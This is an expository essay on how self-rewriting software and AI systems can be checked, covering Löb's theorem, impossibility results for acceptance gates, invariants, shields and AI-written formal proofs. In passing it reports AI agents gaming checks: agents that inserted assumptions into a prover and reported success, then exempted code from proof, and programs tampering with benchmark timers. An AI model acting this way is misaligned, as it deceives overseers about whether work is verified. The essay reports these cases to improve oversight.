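Suppose the library's machine, v0, considers a successor, v1, with a faster proof searcher. Later, v1 will make rewrites based on proofs that v0 has never seen. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares and explains why v0 can't check all those proofs in advance. An agent that could predict its smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *Vingean principle*.

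So v0 needs a general assurance that whatever v1 proves is true. If v1 uses the same axioms and rules of inference, v0 has to prove that its own proofs are reliable. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem rules this out. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) states the theorem in terms of trust. A proof system trusts itself about a statement X if it can prove "if I can prove X, then X is true". By Löb's theorem, a system that trusts itself about X can already prove X, so it can't have this trust in advance for statements it has yet to settle.

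The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let X be "the next rewrite is safe", and let S be "if the system can prove S, then X". Assume the system can prove that if it can prove X, then X is true.

1. Suppose the system could prove S. It could then also prove that it can prove S, and by putting the two together it could prove X.
2. Since it trusts itself about X, it can conclude that X is true.
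3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if the system can prove S, then X. This is exactly what S says, so the system has now proved S.
4. Having proved S, it can carry out step 1 and prove X.

The argument works whether or not X is true. A system that assumed its own proofs were sound for every statement could therefore prove both that the next rewrite is safe and that it is unsafe, so its proofs would not be evidence of safety.

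Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) encountered this problem, now called the Löbian obstacle, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, which studies agents that approve successors much like themselves. They called such agents "tiling" because their design and goals repeat from one to the next, like tiles on a floor.

Simple attempts to build an automatic acceptance test go wrong in two ways, according to *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014). Some agents can't justify even obviously safe rewrites, and others can reason their way into putting off an important task forever. For example, an agent might have to back up the library's catalogue once, on any day it likes. It may wait if it can show that its successor will make the backup. Every successor can use the same argument, so none of them makes it.

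None of this refutes Schmidhuber's theorem, which covers only the rewrites that a machine has proved worthwhile. He argues that the proof of one rewrite already takes into account all the later rewrites it affects. The Löbian obstacle suggests that such proofs will be hardest to find for changes to the proof searcher, which are among the most valuable changes. Proving that a faster subroutine elsewhere is worthwhile is less difficult, because the same searcher would make the later decisions with or without it.

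### Ways around the obstacle

A proof system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable, so an agent can give its successor a weaker system than its own. For instance, the standard axioms of set theory can prove that any finite subset of them is consistent. But each successor can then prove less than the one before. If v0 starts with 20 levels of strength and each rewrite uses up one, v20 has none left and cannot approve v21.

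Stronger assumptions can avoid this decline. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) used HOL4, a program for building and checking proofs, in describing a technique for verifying systems that replace themselves. The technique requires an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, which are infinities so large that standard set theory can't prove they exist. Anyone who relies on the result has to assume that they do.

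Designers can also restrict what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) finds the problem much easier if the successor may think but not act, because the first agent then doesn't need to approve all of the successor's future actions at once. For a program that edits itself, this could mean putting some of its code off limits. As with a protected layer, the system then couldn't improve that code.

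Other proposals change the reasoning itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that the most popular formal logics of knowledge and belief run into the obstacle, and constructs two that avoid it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts approximate trust in a successor for a limited number of steps, but this leaves open what the successor does afterward.

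Reasoning with probabilities can also avoid this problem, because Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this approach to study an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility. They prove that under certain conditions the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent only needs to know the rule it will use to choose later actions, not which actions it will choose.

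The conditions are demanding. Each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one situation and may not trigger another modification. The agent's choices at different times must also not work against each other. They can do so in a game where the agent picks a green or red button twice and forgets its first choice. It wins $10 for picking green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice has less than a one-third chance of being green, red is the better bet. The agent then has a reason to modify itself, because picking green twice would win the most.

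The agent must also be able to judge how good its later choice will be before knowing what it is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found the move, and admit that this requirement almost violates the Vingean principle. They present their theorems as preliminary sketches. An agent that doesn't prefer to modify itself may still be indifferent to whether it does, and Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent could lose its goal that way.

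Proof-based results have also been narrow. *Embedded Agency* (2019) reports that they covered only limited ways of making decisions, such as accepting any outcome above a threshold. MIRI considered it unlikely that real agents would ever base their behavior entirely on formal proofs. Most of today's self-rewriting systems don't, and they use tests to decide whether to accept a change.

### A program that is good if rejected and bad if accepted

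*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) examines whether any automatic gate could always be right. It assumes only that the gate is a computer program that always finishes. A gate is *sound* if every candidate it accepts is a true improvement, and *complete* if it accepts every true improvement. Theorem 1 states that no gate can be both sound and complete for all programs.

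They use a very simple target. The true score J(v) is 1 if program v, when given the input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it is 0. The incumbent outputs 0, so its score is 0. The candidate c contains a copy of the gate and works as follows:

1. It runs the gate on the question of whether to replace the incumbent with c.
2. If the gate accepts c, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects c, it outputs 1.

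| Gate's decision | Output of c | True score of c | Gate's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0 | Adopts a program that is no better |
| Reject | 1 | 1 | Turns down an improvement |

The gate is wrong in both cases. The construction requires c to contain a description of itself, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. Because the gate always finishes, c always produces an output.

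The proof works for almost any target, as long as the score depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, and one possible program scores higher than another. Even a gate designed to measure exactly what the operators want would therefore fail on some candidate.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no program can decide any nontrivial question about the behavior of all programs. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that uses the gate's answer to defeat it. They regard this as a formal counterpart of how real proposers learn to exploit an evaluator. They also checked their first three theorems in Lean, a computer proof checker.

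Theorem 2 shows that generating more candidates and asking the gate for only one good one doesn't restore the guarantee. The gate now receives the code of a proposer that generates a list of candidates, and it must return an improvement whenever the list contains one. Moser and colleagues construct a list in which the first candidate outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 if it doesn't. Every other entry is a copy of the incumbent. If the gate picks the first candidate, it has adopted a program that is no better than the incumbent. If it picks a copy or returns nothing, it has missed an improvement.

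### Random and secret gates

The trick works only if c's copy of the gate gives the same answer as the real gate. A gate that makes random choices could give different answers, but Moser and colleagues prove that such a gate can't exist either, even if it may err on any candidate with a probability of up to one third.

Suppose a randomized gate tosses three coins for each decision. A second program could run the gate on all eight possible sequences of heads and tails and return the majority answer. If the gate accepts a candidate in six of the eight, its chance of accepting is 75 percent, so the second program accepts. The majority answer is always right because the gate's chance of error never exceeds one third. The second program would then be a sound and complete gate with no randomness, but by Theorem 1, no such gate exists.

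Statistical gates such as TRUST don't conflict with this result because their guarantee is weaker. They limit errors in an average score over a defined population of cases, and they can miss improvements without violating that guarantee.

Keeping the gate's code secret prevents a proposer from building c, but c still exists and the gate would still misjudge it. Secrecy therefore protects only against particular proposers, and this protection wears off because a proposer that sees which candidates pass can learn to predict the gate. Changing the gate from one decision to the next doesn't help either, because each possible state of the gate has a candidate that defeats it.

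A proposer with no information about the gate couldn't build such a candidate on purpose. But most self-rewriting systems start each search from versions the gate has accepted, which gives the proposer information about the gate. Moser and colleagues' theorems don't cover human reviewers, so human judgment could do better, but the theorems don't show that it does.

### How limits restore the guarantee

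The impossibility disappears once the gate limits time and the number of proposals. Let J_T(v) be the limited score, which is 1 only if program v outputs 1 within T steps. The gate in Theorem 3 measures this score for the incumbent. It then generates up to B candidates, skips any that the proposer takes too long to produce, runs each of the others for at most T steps, and returns the first that scores higher than the incumbent. Everything it returns therefore improves the limited score. If the proposer produces all B candidates in time and at least one is an improvement, the gate will find one.

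The self-referential candidate now fails because it doesn't have enough time. Suppose T is 1,000 steps, the gate checks ten candidates, and each may take 100 steps to produce. The gate may then need 1,000 + 10 × 1,100 = 12,000 steps. A candidate that first runs the whole gate can't finish within 1,000 steps, so its limited score is 0. The gate can allow some candidates more time, but only if it calculates the limit before it starts.

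Almost every real loop has limits of this kind. A configuration tuner gives each setting an hour, and a coding benchmark stops programs that run too long. But a gate can rerun a program more easily than it can repeat the behavior of the program's users. Moser and colleagues extend Theorem 3 to systems that interact with an environment, but only when the gate can calculate the exact probability of every response. The library can't calculate these probabilities for its readers, so it has to estimate them from samples, which introduces the errors that statistical tests try to control.

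### Three improvements that halve the true score

Theorem 3 protects only the limited score. Moser and colleagues' Proposition 2 shows what can happen to the true score over a series of updates. Suppose the library tests its website on six searches and counts the correct answers that arrive within one second. Version v0 answers all six correctly but takes two seconds each time. Each update makes one search fast and breaks another.

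| Version | Correct and on time | Correct but late | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| v1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| v2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| v3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An acceptance test that always judges the measured score correctly accepts all three updates. The measured score rises from 0 to 3, while the true score, which counts every correct answer however late it arrives, falls from 6 to 3. The change in the measured score exceeds the change in the true score by (3 − 0) − (3 − 6) = 6 points. The same pattern works for any even number of tasks and always ends with half of them broken.

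No candidate runs or predicts the gate, the measurements contain no noise, and nobody is trying to cheat. Whether the updates do harm depends on how much a late answer is worth. If readers always left after one second, v3 would be the best version. This example is built on the assumption that a late answer is worth as much as a prompt one, which is closer to the truth for someone looking for an obscure pamphlet.

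Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the short time limit for routine decisions and occasionally re-evaluating with a longer one. With a limit of three seconds, v0 scores 6 and v3 scores 3. The library should keep v0, or at least its result on the longer test, because a score of 3 out of 6 doesn't by itself show a decline. If it re-evaluates after every second update, this chain can break at most two searches before anyone notices. If the longer test takes ten times as long as the routine one, running it after every 20 updates adds about half to the total testing time.

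The longer test could also miss the same losses in versions that take four seconds per answer. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of re-evaluations. Extra time reveals only losses that depend on time, so it would not expose a missing permission check.

### Do worst-case theorems matter for real loops?

Theorems 1 and 2 show that every gate fails somewhere, but not how often. Moser and colleagues say that useful gates and genuine self-improvement remain possible. Programmers rely every day on compilers that check code for errors, despite Rice's theorem. Schmidhuber similarly defends the Gödel machine by noting that Rice's theorem concerns infinite domains, while the machine has a limited life and will meet only a limited number of events.

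The theorems show that no automatic reviewer can stop every bad update to any program without ever blocking a good one, so a company that promises this is promising something impossible. It can defend a narrower promise that states the time limit, the kinds of edit and the score it covers.

Proposition 2 seems the more serious warning for systems now in use. The programs that tampered with timers in the GPU studies didn't have to contain a copy of the evaluator, because repeated search was enough to find its weak points. The library's 300-millisecond cutoff was an even simpler trade. Time limits prevent the self-referential trick but not such trades, some of which they cause.

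### What a sound gate can still offer

A gate can easily be sound if it doesn't have to be complete, since a gate that rejects everything is sound. A more useful sound gate accepts a candidate only if it comes with a proof of improvement. The gate only has to check the proof, and that check always finishes, even if the proposer took years to find the proof. The Gödel machine uses this kind of gate.

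An acceptance test that requires a proof of improvement misses infinitely many improvements. In Theorem 1, an incumbent program that runs forever scores 0, so any candidate that outputs 1 is better. To prove that the candidate is better, the proposer has to prove that the incumbent never stops, and no sound proof system can do that for every program that runs forever.

In return, the guarantee doesn't weaken with repetition. If every update comes with a valid proof that J has risen, the system is still better than v0 after 5,000 updates. These proofs require a formal definition of J, which the library doesn't have. Proving that each update improves P95 latency would give the same lasting guarantee, but only for P95 latency.

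An acceptance test can also use proofs only for safety and check improvement in other ways. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) compares a gate that proves updates safe with a classifier that judges them by features such as the size of a change. If safe and unsafe updates can have the same features, a classifier that accepts at least some safe updates will sometimes accept an unsafe one.

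The difference between a classifier and a gate that requires proof grows over a long run. Suppose the features of safe and unsafe updates differ by one standard deviation on average, and operators will tolerate one expected mistake in a million unsafe proposals. The best possible classifier would then accept only about 87 of a million safe proposals. A sound gate that could prove half of them safe would accept 500,000 and make no mistakes. Proof has this advantage only if the gate can prove that many updates safe.

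Scrivens's example of a sound gate uses a limit L on how far a system's behavior can move for each unit of change in its weights. If the current behavior is a distance m from the nearest unsafe behavior, any change in the weights smaller than m/L is safe. With m at 0.5 and L at 10, the gate can accept every change smaller than 0.05. Such a gate accepted 35.2 percent of safe changes in a test with 147,456 adjustable numbers on GPT-2, a small language model. But Scrivens had to estimate L, so the guarantee depends on the estimate. If the true value were 20, a change of just under 0.05 could move the behavior by almost 1, twice the safe distance. Scrivens obtained a guarantee without estimates only for systems with up to 17,408 adjustable numbers.

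Repeated updates also use up the safe distance. In the example, a change of 0.04 can move the behavior by 0.4 and leave only 0.1, so the next change must be smaller than 0.01. The gate has to measure the safe distance again after each update, or count every change from the version it last measured. If it allowed another 0.05 each time, the second update could be unsafe.

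## Constraints enforced on every version

Scrivens's gate has to keep measuring the safe distance because each update can use some of it up. Other properties don't get used up. For example, if the library's first website checks permissions before showing a restricted record, and every rewrite the gate permits keeps that check working, then version 5,000 also checks permissions.

A property of this kind is an *inductive invariant*. Write I(v) for "version v has the property". Then I is an inductive invariant if:

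1. I(v0) is true.
2. Whenever I(v) is true and the gate permits a rewrite of v into v′, I(v′) is also true.

Version v0 has the property by condition 1, so v1 has it by condition 2, and so does every later version.

A property can be true of the current version without being inductive. Suppose the library's site still contains an old search page that skips the permission check, but no link leads there. The site reveals no restricted records. If the gate permits any rewrite that changes only links, though, a candidate could link to the old page and expose them. The library needs a stronger property, such as "all code that reads restricted records checks permissions first". Changing a link can't break that one. (The old page breaks it already, so the library has to delete the page before it starts.)

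Limiting the change from one version to the next doesn't produce an invariant, because small permitted losses can add up, as in bio-creep.

Operators can secure condition 2 by allowing only kinds of rewrite that cannot break the property, or by checking that each candidate still has the property. Both the wording of the property and the checker have to be in the protected layer. Anything the property doesn't cover can still drift.

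### Rewrites that must give the same answers

A very strict invariant requires every version to give the same answers as v0, so a rewrite can change only how the system produces them. Compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, work under this rule when they rewrite code to make it faster. A mistake in a rewrite can silently break a correct program. *Translation validation* compares the code before and after each rewrite instead of proving the whole compiler correct.

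Lopes and Regehr, in *Alive2 Part 1*, introduce a tool that does this for LLVM, a widely used compiler framework. Alive2 checks for *refinement*, which is slightly looser than equality. Programming languages leave some behavior undefined, meaning that they promise nothing about what happens, and compilers may take advantage of this. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, set out the rule for every possible input:

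- If the old code returns a definite value, the new code must return the same value.
- If the old code returns a meaningless value, as some additions do when the result is too large, the new code may return any value but must not trigger fully undefined behavior.
- If the old code triggers fully undefined behavior, the new code may do anything.

Lopes and Regehr's example starts with a function that divides x by y. In LLVM, dividing by zero is undefined. The rewritten function returns 8888 if y is zero and otherwise divides as before.

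| Input | Plain division | Division with a test for zero |
|---|---|---|
| x = 12, y = 3 | 4 | 4 |
| x = 12, y = 0 | Undefined | 8888 |

Alive2 accepts adding the test for zero, because the two functions agree wherever the original has a defined result. It rejects removing the test and reports y = 0 as a counterexample, because the function with the test returns 8888 there, while plain division is undefined.

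If v1 refines v0 and v2 refines v1, then v2 refines v0, so no number of such rewrites can change a definite answer that v0 gave. The library's 300-millisecond cutoff would fail this check because v0 finds the obscure pamphlet and the candidate returns an empty page. The check would also preserve v0's mistakes, so if v0 wrongly leaves a book out of its results, every later version has to leave it out too.

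The comparison ignores running time. On Lopes and Regehr's list, a rewrite fails if it returns a different answer, becomes undefined where the original was definite, or treats memory differently. An optimizer needs the freedom to change running time, but that freedom can also do harm. Suppose the library's site checks a reader's four-digit PIN by comparing all four digits, and a candidate stops at the first wrong one. The candidate accepts exactly the same PINs, so it passes, and it is a little faster. But its response time reveals how many of the leading digits are right. Someone who can measure that time precisely needs at most 40 guesses instead of 10,000.

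The guarantee also depends on an accurate model of LLVM's language. In the version that Lopes and Regehr describe, Alive2 follows a loop for only one pass, so it misses errors that first appear on the second. It does not check changes that span several functions, and it sometimes runs out of time. Even so, it found 27 bugs when they ran it on LLVM's own test suite of about 22,000 files, all of which were passing. A typical test of a rewrite that turns division into a bit shift might only look for a shift instruction in the result, whereas Alive2 checks whether the new code means the same thing as the old code.

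### Proofs that come with the code

Most self-rewriting systems need to change their answers as well as their speed. A gate for these systems can require the proposer to prove a narrower property. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, devised this arrangement for running programs from untrusted sources.

The computer's owner, whom Necula calls the code consumer, publishes a safety policy that lists the permitted operations and the conditions for each. The code producer writes the program and a proof that it obeys the policy. When the program arrives, the consumer's software derives from the code a logical statement that, if true, guarantees compliance, then checks that the proof establishes it. After this one quick check, the program can run any number of times. If someone alters the code on the way, the proof will usually fail the check, and if it still passes, the altered code also obeys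 the policy.

Necula's main example is a short piece of machine code that adds up the numbers in a list. The policy forbids the code from reading memory outside its own data. The proof relies on a loop invariant, an inductive invariant that holds across passes through a loop rather than across versions. The invariant is that at the start of every pass, one register (a storage slot in the processor) holds a valid list and another holds an integer. The proof shows that this is true before the first pass, that each pass preserves it, and that the policy's final condition follows when the loop ends.

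The final condition requires only that the result be an integer. A program that always returned 0 would meet it just as well as one that added correctly. Proof-carrying code fixes the policy and the proof checker and assumes that the processor behaves as the formal rules describe, but it does not require the program to be useful.

In a self-rewriting loop, the proposer would be the producer, supplying a proof with each version, and the gate would be the consumer, checking that proof without relying on any assumption about the previous version. The library could require a proof that a candidate reads restricted records only after checking permissions, and still use statistical tests to judge whether the candidate helps readers.

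### Checks on each action

Nobody can yet prove much about what a large language model will do, but a separate program can check its actions one at a time. A *shield* sits between a system and its surroundings and replaces any action that would break a safety rule. The *Simplex architecture*, which engineers developed for control systems, pairs a complicated controller with a simple, verified one. A monitor switches control to the simple one before the system reaches a state it can't recover from. In both designs, the complicated part can rewrite itself freely, provided it can't edit the shield, the monitor or the backup.

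Some rules concern only the present action. For example, the library could place a small program between its website and its records to refuse any request for a restricted record unless the reader has permission. The program has to check the reader's permissions, but it does not have to predict anything.

Other rules require a forecast. A self-rewriting controller might save electricity by switching off the fans in a server room where the temperature must never exceed 30 degrees. With the fans off, the temperature rises by at most 2 degrees a minute, and the fans take three minutes to start cooling once they are switched on. The room can warm by another 6 degrees in that time, so the fans have to go on by the time it reaches 24.

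Suppose the controller outputs a command to leave the fans off for another minute. At 22 degrees, the shield allows the command because the room will reach 24 at most. At 23 degrees, the room might reach 25, and then 31 before the fans took effect, so the shield switches them on instead. The shield maintains the invariant "the room is at 24 degrees or below, or the fans are on."

The guarantee holds only if the figures of 2 degrees and three minutes, which are a model of the environment, are accurate. Suppose a rewrite of another tuner packs more work onto the servers, and the room now warms by 3 degrees a minute. The shield's rule is now wrong, but the shield still follows it exactly and lets the fans stay off at 22 degrees. The room reaches 25, the shield reacts, and the temperature climbs to 34.

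A shield also leaves the system free to do anything within the safe region. If the score penalizes only electricity use, the controller will tend to keep the room as warm as the shield permits, even if the heat shortens the servers' lives. If the shield overrides the controller more often from version to version, operators can tell that the controller is moving toward behavior that only the shield prevents.

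### A tuner that avoids slow settings

A database tuner can avoid untried configurations that might run too slowly, even though it can't prove how fast they will run. *Towards Dynamic and Safe Configuration Tuning for Cloud Databases* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2022) presents OnlineTune, which adjusts a database while people are using it. Earlier tuners tried configurations on a copy, where bad ones didn't affect users. In one such test, 50 to 70 percent of their recommendations were worse than the default, and the tuning twice hung the system by allocating more memory than the machine had.

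OnlineTune chooses a new configuration every three minutes. From past trials under similar workloads, it predicts the performance of a configuration x as an average μ(x) with an uncertainty σ(x). It treats x as safe only if

μ(x) − βσ(x) > τ,

where τ is the performance of the default configuration and β sets the degree of caution. Suppose β is 2 and the default handles 1,000 transactions a second.

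| Configuration | Prediction (μ) | Uncertainty (σ) | Cautious estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,050 | 20 | 1,010 | Allow |
| B | 1,200 | 120 | 960 | Reject |
| B, after trials of similar settings | 1,200 | 80 | 1,040 | Allow |

B looked better than A from the start, but it might have been slower than the default. Trials near B reduce this uncertainty until OnlineTune can allow B, so the permitted region spreads outward from settings that have already worked. Within that region, OnlineTune usually picks the configuration with the highest *optimistic* estimate, μ(x) + βσ(x), which favors promising settings whose performance is less certain.

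Zhang and colleagues compared OnlineTune with tuners designed for offline use on three changing workloads. Over 400 rounds, between 22.2 and 97.8 percent of the other tuners' recommendations were slower than the default. OnlineTune made 91.0 to 99.5 percent fewer such recommendations and caused no system failures. Its total performance over the run was 14.4 to 165.3 percent better, partly because the others spent so much time on bad settings.

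OnlineTune's caution sometimes made tuning slower and less effective. On an unchanging order-processing workload, its best configuration was 17.0 percent better than the experts' default, while a standard tuner's was 20.0 percent better. OnlineTune also took 176 rounds to get close to the best result, compared with 74 for the standard tuner. But on the other two unchanging workloads, OnlineTune found better configurations than the standard tuner.

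OnlineTune needs at least one safe configuration to start from and a good estimate of how the default would perform under each workload. Its predictions also assume that similar values have similar effects. This assumption fails for a MySQL setting that limits how many threads can work at once, where 0 means no limit. The statistical model treats 0 and 1 as similar, but a limit of one thread can cripple the database. OnlineTune relies on a handwritten rule to exclude such values.

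A larger gap is that "safe" here means only "faster than the default". Turning off the disk writes that protect a customer's payment would make a configuration look safer by this measure. Experts could write a rule to forbid it, but if OnlineTune's model keeps recommending a setting that a rule excludes, OnlineTune eventually tries the setting and loosens the rule after enough good results. This is sensible for a rule of thumb about speed, but it could also loosen a rule that protects payments in a crash. *Why Database Manuals Are Not Enough* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses measured performance to update confidence in tuning rules, so its method also suits rules about speed.

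### Rules from the manual

Some rules don't need a performance test because the database's documentation already states them. For example, the number of connections PostgreSQL reserves for administrators must be smaller than the total number of connections. Lan, Zhang and Dragut (2026), in *CATUNE*, ran a tuner without this rule, and 9 of its 200 trial configurations, all of which had broken the rule, could not start the database.

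CATune uses a language model to find such ordering rules in the manual, then builds every configuration to satisfy them. For example, it first sets the total number of connections to 80, then picks a reserved number below 80. When Lan and colleagues instead sampled settings at random and discarded configurations that broke a rule, they had to generate 15,992 to get 100 valid ones.

They also tried penalizing configurations that broke the rules instead of banning them. On an order-processing workload, the ban improved throughput by 53.5 percent over the ordinary tuner, and the penalty improved it by 38.3 percent. The tuner with the penalty still tried configurations that could never have worked.

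Missing a rule makes CATune waste some trials, but a false rule can do more damage by permanently excluding the best settings. In a separate comparison, CATune's valid rules raised final performance 59 percent above the ordinary tuner's. When Lan and colleagues added two false rules that a simpler extraction method had produced, performance fell to 32 percent below the ordinary tuner's. CATune therefore has the language model quote its evidence and check its own work, and drops any rule that the manual doesn't clearly support.

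These constraints hold in every version because CATune never generates a configuration that breaks them. They guarantee that the settings are in a valid order, but a valid order is weak evidence that the database will keep its records in a crash.

*AgenticDB* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a broader set of checks to a database tuner. A language model diagnoses what is slowing the database and proposes changes, and ordinary code checks each proposal against hardware limits, known conflicts and a list of dangerous settings. In one case the model proposed weaker isolation between transactions, which changes what simultaneous users can see of each other's work. MySQL supports that setting, but the code rejected it because it would have changed the task instead of speeding it up. The check took less than a hundredth of a second and saved about 90 seconds of testing. If a proposal passes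 the checks and the database still fails, AgenticDB repairs the configuration or goes back to the last safe one.

A validator of this kind protects only what its developers list. OtterTune's developers barred changes to the MySQL setting that controls disk writes at commit, but Yang and colleagues mention it as one the model may adjust when log writes slow the database down. Whether a payment survives a crash then depends on which values of that setting the validator forbids.

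### What cheaper proofs change

Proofs give stronger guarantees than predictions or lists of bad settings, but people have had to write most proofs by hand. Liao and colleagues note that a proof often needs ten times as much code as the program it covers. In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann forecast that AI would bring formal verification into ordinary software development. Language models make mistakes in proofs, but a proof checker rejects invalid ones and the model can try again.

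Work from 2026 largely supports this forecast. Liao and colleagues built Trivet, a system that checks LLVM rewrites using a language model. Ordinary software outlines a proof, settles the routine cases and leaves gaps for the model to fill. The model also looks for an input on which the rewrite fails. The proof checker Lean must confirm either result. Trivet proved all 74 valid rewrites in the test and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. It handled ten rewrites on which Alive2 ran out of time, and it proved some loops correct for any number of iterations.

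Such proofs no longer require specialized AI systems. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that a general coding agent, Claude Code, got better results when given whole theorems than tools designed for the purpose. A prepared outline can still save money, which matters if a loop needs a proof for every candidate. On the rewrites that Trivet could prove with or without an outline, using one cut the average cost by 88 percent.

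In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) describes supervising AI agents that wrote and verified about 78,000 lines of security software, including encryption routines and a messaging program. An automatic prover confirmed 49,280 conditions. One encryption scheme took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for something comparable. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold reduction in working time but stresses that this comes from a single comparison. A live loop could not wait six weeks for proof work on every new version, but one that changes its code once a day might be able to wait a few hours.

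The proofs for the messaging program and the newer encryption schemes rule out errors such as reading beyond the end of a list, but they don't show that the program computes the right result. Only a few of the components called "verified", such as the standard hash functions, have proofs that they do.

Large programs were still difficult in the summer of 2026. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write both the code and the proofs for 43 software projects with several interdependent parts. The best agent completed 27. It tended to work on each requirement separately, but the harder projects needed a shared set of intermediate results.

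### Does the difficulty move from proving to specifying?

A program can pass a valid proof and still be wrong, because the proof covers only the conditions someone has stated. Philipp's agents wrote a program for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login in which both computers derive encryption keys by combining several values in a fixed order. The agent swapped two of the values. The prover still confirmed every condition, because nobody had included the correct order among them. The two computers appeared to connect normally, but the first encrypted message failed when the other computer was running OpenSSH, an independent program. If both computers had been running the agent's program, the message would probably have gone through, because both would have used the same wrong order.

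Even careful specifications contain errors. Ye and colleagues reviewed every requirement in their benchmark by hand, then let agents submit formal proofs that a requirement was impossible to meet or that the reference program was wrong. These proofs exposed several mistakes that the reviewers had missed, but they would not expose a requirement that is merely too weak. In one example, a simple bank, a new account must have a balance of zero. A program that created the account and erased everyone else's money would satisfy that requirement on its own. The benchmark therefore places several overlapping requirements on each operation.

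An agent can also make a proof easier by changing what has to be proved. When one of Philipp's agents could not prove some conditions, it inserted commands that made the prover assume them, and reported success. Philipp banned this, and the agent began marking sections of code as exempt from proof. Philipp could not ban exemptions entirely, because code that communicates with the network needs them. The protected layer therefore has to include the specification, the list of assumptions, and the list of code that the proof covers. Trivet accepts a proof only if the theorem and the two versions of the code are unchanged and the proof has no gaps and uses only standard axioms.

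Moving the difficulty from the code to the specification can still be worthwhile. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes that engineers review a specification of about 25 lines instead of 5,000 lines of generated code. Some of the specification may not need close review either. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), a team used many coding agents to verify xv6, a small operating system. The agents wrote specifications for individual functions, but people mainly had to get the system's overall theorem right. The team did not have to trust most of the function specifications, because if two of them conflicted in a way that mattered, the proof of the overall theorem would fail.

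They can also test a specification, as *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recommends. One way is fuzzing, which means running software on large numbers of generated inputs. The library could also remove the permission check from a copy of its website and try to prove the copy safe. If the proof succeeded, the specification would be missing a requirement.

Making proofs easier to produce helps the library most with rules it can already state exactly. The rule "No reader receives a restricted record without permission" is short enough for a librarian to review, and an agent could prove that the code obeys it after every rewrite. The library's target still has no formal definition, so a loop could preserve the permission rule through thousands of versions while making the catalogue steadily less useful.

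## Old test results, rollback and recovery

An agent could prove after every rewrite that no reader receives a restricted record without permission, but the rules for permission can change while the code stays the same. Suppose the library joins a network of universities, and readers now lose the right to see restricted records when their university leaves the network. A version of the website that passed every test last month may then show records to people who have lost that right.

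### How a saved permission becomes unsafe

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied this kind of failure in programs that language models had rewritten to reduce their running cost. Each program handled requests for protected actions, such as reading a file or using a tool. The original program, called the *founder*, asked a permission service before every action. In their main example, this check cost 12 units and the action itself cost 1. A program could instead look up the version number of the requester's token, the digital pass that carries the permission, at a cost of 1 unit.

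An obvious way to save money is to cache the answer. The rewritten program checks once and stores the decision with the token's version number. On later requests it looks up only the version number and reuses the decision if the number hasn't changed. For 100 permitted requests with one token, the founder costs 100 × 13 = 1,300 units, and the rewritten program costs 12 + 100 × 2 = 212. Both programs act correctly as long as every change in permission also changes the version number.

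Then the service introduces delegation, so one token's permission can depend on a grant to another token further up a chain. If someone revokes that grant, the lower token loses its permission but keeps its version number. The rewritten program continues to act, but the founder stops because it checks with the service each time and the service applies the new rule.

Zhang and colleagues used fixed language models to edit the programs, so only the programs changed. In each generation, the editor wrote two candidates, with instructions to preserve all the permission rules. Each test was a stream of requests mixed with events such as revocations. The simulated environment kept its own record of every protected action, so a program couldn't conceal an unauthorized one. A program that refused everything also failed, because it left permitted work undone. The researchers used one set of tests to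 determine which programs could run and to give the editor feedback, another to support rollback, and a hidden set to measure the outcome.

The researchers ran 72 histories, 24 each with Qwen3 Coder, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. After four generations, they introduced a rule that no earlier test had covered. In half the histories the rule covered delegation, and in the rest it let a resource's classification rise above a token's clearance without changing the token. After the change, 22 of GPT's 24 programs were unsafe, meaning that they carried out unauthorized actions. Sonnet's programs tended to leave permitted work undone, while Qwen's stayed correct.

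All 72 founders also stayed correct, so the new rule alone doesn't explain the failures. They came from an assumption the rewrites had added.

In a separate experiment on other permission tasks, where the rules never changed, GPT's histories ran a correct program in all 792 generations. A clean record under fixed rules can therefore be a poor guide to what happens when the rules change. Cursor's regression tests have the same limit, since they can only check a new model against requirements someone has already written down.

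### Old scores in the archive

The unsafe programs were easy to repair. In histories where the gate tested the incumbent and its candidates under the new rule, no unsafe program ran in any of the next six generations. Failures persisted in systems that archived earlier programs and kept using those programs' old scores.

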